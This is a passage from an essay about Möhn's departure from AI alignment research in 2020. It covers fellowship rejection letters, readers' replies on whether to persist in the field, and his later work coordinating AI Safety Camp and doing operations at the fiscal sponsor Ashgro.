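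Rejected applicants don't always learn why they were turned down. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) looks at rejection letters from about 20 organisations, collected by the author and colleagues. Almost all advise people to reapply, and nearly half recommend BlueDot Impact's courses, which is little use to someone who has already taken them. A few organisations sent only a few generic sentences, but others did much better. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, and MATS sent long comments on their test, many written by a language model, to one person who had reached the third stage. The post also mentions people who can't take part because of visas, location, money or timing, but leaves them out of its main categories because their difficulty is unrelated to talent. Möhn would have been one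 of them in 2020, when he could not afford to take up his place at AI Safety Camp.

Applicants also have to keep track of many programmes with short application windows. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists when applications for each one usually open, so it stays useful between rounds. Möhn's calendar was based on the same idea. MATS says its first form takes one to two hours, far less than the week Möhn could spend on a job application, but people usually apply to more than one programme. Pranjal Garg, who had been applying in AI safety for several months, mostly without success, writes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) that applying mainly means reading mentors' pages, "project after project".

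Nearly all of these programmes train researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* objects to this because, it says, there is broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety. A programme that judged Möhn mainly on research would have made little use of the strengths he described to Linsefors. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders that also accepts generalists who want to start new AI safety projects (MATS, 2026).

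## Staying, leaving and returning: replies and the author's later work

When Möhn quit, he could have returned to part-time work and kept studying. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, his reason for not doing so is mostly about motivation. "I spent four years doing 'what I should do' and was ultimately unsuccessful," he writes, and now he would try what was fun. For him that meant software development (including machine-learning software), operations (the administrative work that keeps an organisation running) and probably management.

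He also tried to explain the failure with an idea from Jim Collins, a writer on business, that people are "encoded" for certain kinds of work. On this view, Möhn was probably encoded for software and management, not for theory or reading research articles. But he was sceptical of the idea, and a reader who shared his doubts quoted a passage from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that criticises one of Collins's books. Möhn replied that some activities must lead to success more often than others, and that research like Collins's can at least suggest which. He did not say that he had no talent for research, though he plainly disliked much of it.

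Ideally, he would have worked directly on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but he thought such a job would be hard to find because he wanted to work remotely. One alternative was earning to give, taking a paid job and donating part of the income. The other was to build up an income that would support him while he did direct work, so that he would no longer need funders. He could save enough to retire early, or start a "lifestyle business" of the kind the author Tim Ferriss recommends, a small company that supports its owner without taking up all their time. Either way, he would have had to spend years doing something else first.

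The second half of the title, "you better stay", gets almost no support in the text. Möhn tells readers not to abandon alignment research, but he doesn't argue for this or say who should stay and for how long. Some of his readers said more about this.

### Replies on persistence

The longest reply came from a commenter who had once given up too. They had joined mailing lists about future technologies around 1999 and become excited about existential risk, but by 2004 or 2005 they felt unsuited to alignment research and mostly stopped hoping to contribute. In 2011 they dropped out of a PhD and became a software engineer, which brought in money and, for the first time, confidence. Funding other people's research still seemed the best way to help. In 2017, after a period of hard thinking and writing, they noticed that they might have something of their own to add. By 2020 they were working on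 alignment unpaid, as a sort of hobby, on topics that seemed neglected. They hoped Möhn would keep reading and commenting in case he, too, had something to say one day. Möhn promised to keep in touch with the field.

On this view, it can take many years to find out what someone is able to contribute. An unrelated job pays the rent, so the person has no funder to convince and is under little strain. But this path is slow. The commenter was away for about twelve years and admitted that their biggest impact might be having made the field a little larger and more active. There is also a selection effect, since people who left in 2005 and lost interest would not have been reading LessWrong in 2020 to comment.

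After reading the essay, a newcomer who had worried about not becoming established fast enough decided to slow down and enter the field properly only if it seemed a good long-term fit. Möhn agreed that working on projects meant for the public so early had been bad for him, and suggested talking to experienced people at some of the conferences that had just moved online. The master's student who resolved to settle on an area sooner was in more of a hurry, but the two plans are compatible because someone can choose a subject quickly and still take years to learn it. The newcomer's plan doesn't cover how to fund those years.

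Another reader appreciated the essay whether or not anyone stayed because of it. The reader wrote that talking openly about what happens when things don't work out helps people understand what they are signing up for.

### The case for quitting sooner

In late 2022, a former researcher gave the opposite advice in a comment on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a LessWrong post by someone about to drop out of Stanford to work on alignment. The post objects to telling people they are "X% researchers" who should stay in alignment only if X is above a threshold Y. It argues that nobody can say with much confidence after one year how good a researcher someone will become, because people can improve.

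The former researcher had been below the threshold and wished they had given up earlier. Trying to do AI safety had made them suffer, and they were glad to have a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning instead. They suspected a blunt warning not to try would have helped, although they weren't sure they would have believed it. They also wanted career advice based only on the reader's own interests, such as earning good money and not burning out. They said people choosing a university or an ordinary job can easily find such advice, but guides to AI safety careers are also written with the wider cause in mind.

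Such a warning is useful only if someone can tell early who is below the threshold. Two other commenters saw a case for selection. One compared alignment to medicine, where exams keep out weak candidates because bad doctors do harm. This commenter argued that bad alignment work can do harm too, and that most of it took place outside institutions with such filters, so people should to some extent filter themselves. The other thought it made sense to look only for exceptional people if nobody knows how to train them and they are worth a thousand times as much as good ones, but not if they are worth three times as much.

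But early judgements can be wrong. In 2015, a senior member of the community told another participant that they were probably not smart enough for alignment, then said two years later that this had been a mistake. The participant added that they hadn't done much impressive alignment research yet, so the first judgement may still turn out to be right. Even MATS, with thousands of applications to learn from, can only partly predict how well its fellows will do.

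Another commenter in the same discussion drew a distinction that fits Möhn better than any threshold. Some people are excited about alignment but not yet good at it, and they may improve and will at least enjoy themselves. Others work on it from a vague sense of obligation, and the commenter worried most about them, since creative research probably needs some enthusiasm. One reply described the strain at its worst, in people who expect the world to end, come to see every day off as a personal failure, and also believe they are not good enough to help.

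Möhn's phrase "what I should do" suggests obligation, but he doesn't seem to have been desperate. He kept up his sports, his Japanese and his sleep, and he thanked nearly everyone he had dealt with. If enthusiasm is the test, he was right to leave, however talented he was. But it is hard to be sure, since research may have stopped being fun for him partly because it was going badly.

More recent advice to would-be researchers often doesn't require them to choose between staying and quitting. People cramming alignment mainly out of fear can step back and be useful in other ways. Those who want to do research can start on evenings and weekends, without waiting for an organisation to hire them, and quit their jobs once they have saved enough to live on for about three years, which would be $180,000 at Möhn's $5,000 a month.

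*Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, for which Leong spoke to Möhn, and the 2023 overview of funding both link to his essay, as do three forum comments. The first comment, from 25 May 2021, is under a post called "What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?" Möhn may have written the comment himself, since he made two additions to the essay that day. The other two, from July 2023 and May 2025, are under the short notes that Lucie Philippon and Ram Potham keep on LessWrong.

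### A software job and the fifth camp

Möhn soon found a software job and told his readers that, luckily, it was a high-impact one. He seems to have added that it was not in existential risk, but a typo makes this uncertain. He didn't name the company, but in a later LessWrong comment, posting as rmoehn, he recommended some apps for cognitive behavioural therapy and disclosed that two of them, Mind Ease and UpLift, came from companies closely related to his employer. UpLift, an app for treating depression, is a product of Spark Wave, which Spencer Greenberg founded in 2016 to create socially beneficial software startups, according to the EA Forum's *Spark Wave* page. Möhn therefore probably worked for Spark Wave or one of its sister companies.

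Möhn was back in AI safety, at least on the side, within seven months of quitting. From October 2020 to January 2021 he coordinated the application process for the fifth AI Safety Camp. Some participants got the kind of help he had wanted for himself. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a team of five that worked on reinforcement learning in safety-critical situations with an outside research mentor. Another team planned to present its work at a workshop in 2021 and then submit it to a journal.

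### Ashgro

Möhn later took a job at Ashgro, a US charity that handles administration for AI safety projects. His EA Forum profile lists him as an operations associate there, still living in Kagoshima, but gives no starting date. When Ashgro advertised for another operations associate, the hiring process included an interview with the future manager, "Richard". Möhn referred readers to a list of grants from 2025 in a comment on the advertisement, so the comment dates from that year or later.

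The job is remote operations work with some management, in direct support of AI safety. This is close to what he had wanted in 2020 and thought hard to find. The essay may have had nothing to do with his getting the job. He could have got it through the camp, through people he knew from his research years, or by simply applying.

Ashgro's main service is fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. Some funders, especially private foundations, require their grants to go to a US public charity, and setting one up takes a lot of time and money. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, the project instead legally becomes part of Ashgro, and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro then receives the grants, keeps a fee of typically 5% to 10%, and handles accounting, legal work and tax compliance. Project leaders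 can look up how much money they have left. They still pay income tax on their salaries and must follow the rules for charities, which forbid supporting election candidates and limit lobbying. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* notes that the sponsor must also check that the money serves a charitable purpose.

According to the advertisement, the work has included sending invoices to the UK government, telling projects which expenses they may claim, and working out how to withhold tax from prize money. Ashgro's staff once had to find out why the money from a set of grants wasn't arriving, and help the projects this left short of cash. In a testimonial on Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of the website AI Safety Info credits the charity with helping to pay a team spread around the world.

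Ashgro mentions independent researchers with a grant as good candidates for sponsorship. Möhn was one in 2019, and did his own accounts and taxes. On his funding of about $45,000, the fee would have been between $2,250 and $4,500. The time saved may not have been worth that much to him, since Christiano was willing to pay him directly. Sponsorship would have let him approach funders that give only to charities, but he would still have had to persuade one of them to fund his research. The idea had come up briefly under his essay, after Linsefors suggested that he sponsor another researcher. Someone mentioned the trouble of making such donations tax-deductible, and the next suggestion was to ask the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to be the go-between.

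"JJ" is JJ Hepburn, whose earlier organisation, AI Safety Support, had also offered fiscal sponsorship. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn announced an indefinite pause and, when readers asked why, named burnout and a lack of funds. The organisation had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. Hepburn later learned that the fund was short of money too, and that it would already have rejected the application if the application had fallen below its usual standard. Meanwhile, a donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, wrongly assuming that the fund's silence meant it had doubts. Möhn, by contrast, had guessed that he lacked people to vouch for him.

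Ashgro gets most of its income from fees, so it depends less on any one funder's decision, though its projects still need grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Ashgro as the receiving charity for seven grants and half of an eighth, totaling about $1.6 million. Fees of 5% to 10% on that sum would be $80,000 to $160,000. One of the grants is $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, although $110,000 of it depends on donations from others.

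Möhn is now involved in hiring. The first step of Ashgro's application process takes less than fifteen minutes for someone with a résumé ready. It includes a work sample, which Ashgro anonymises before review, and knowledge of AI safety is welcome but not required. On the EA Forum, Möhn criticised a post about hiring for considering the downsides for the organisation but not for people who put a lot of work into applying for a role that it then leaves unfilled. He added that he spends more time hiring than applying for jobs.
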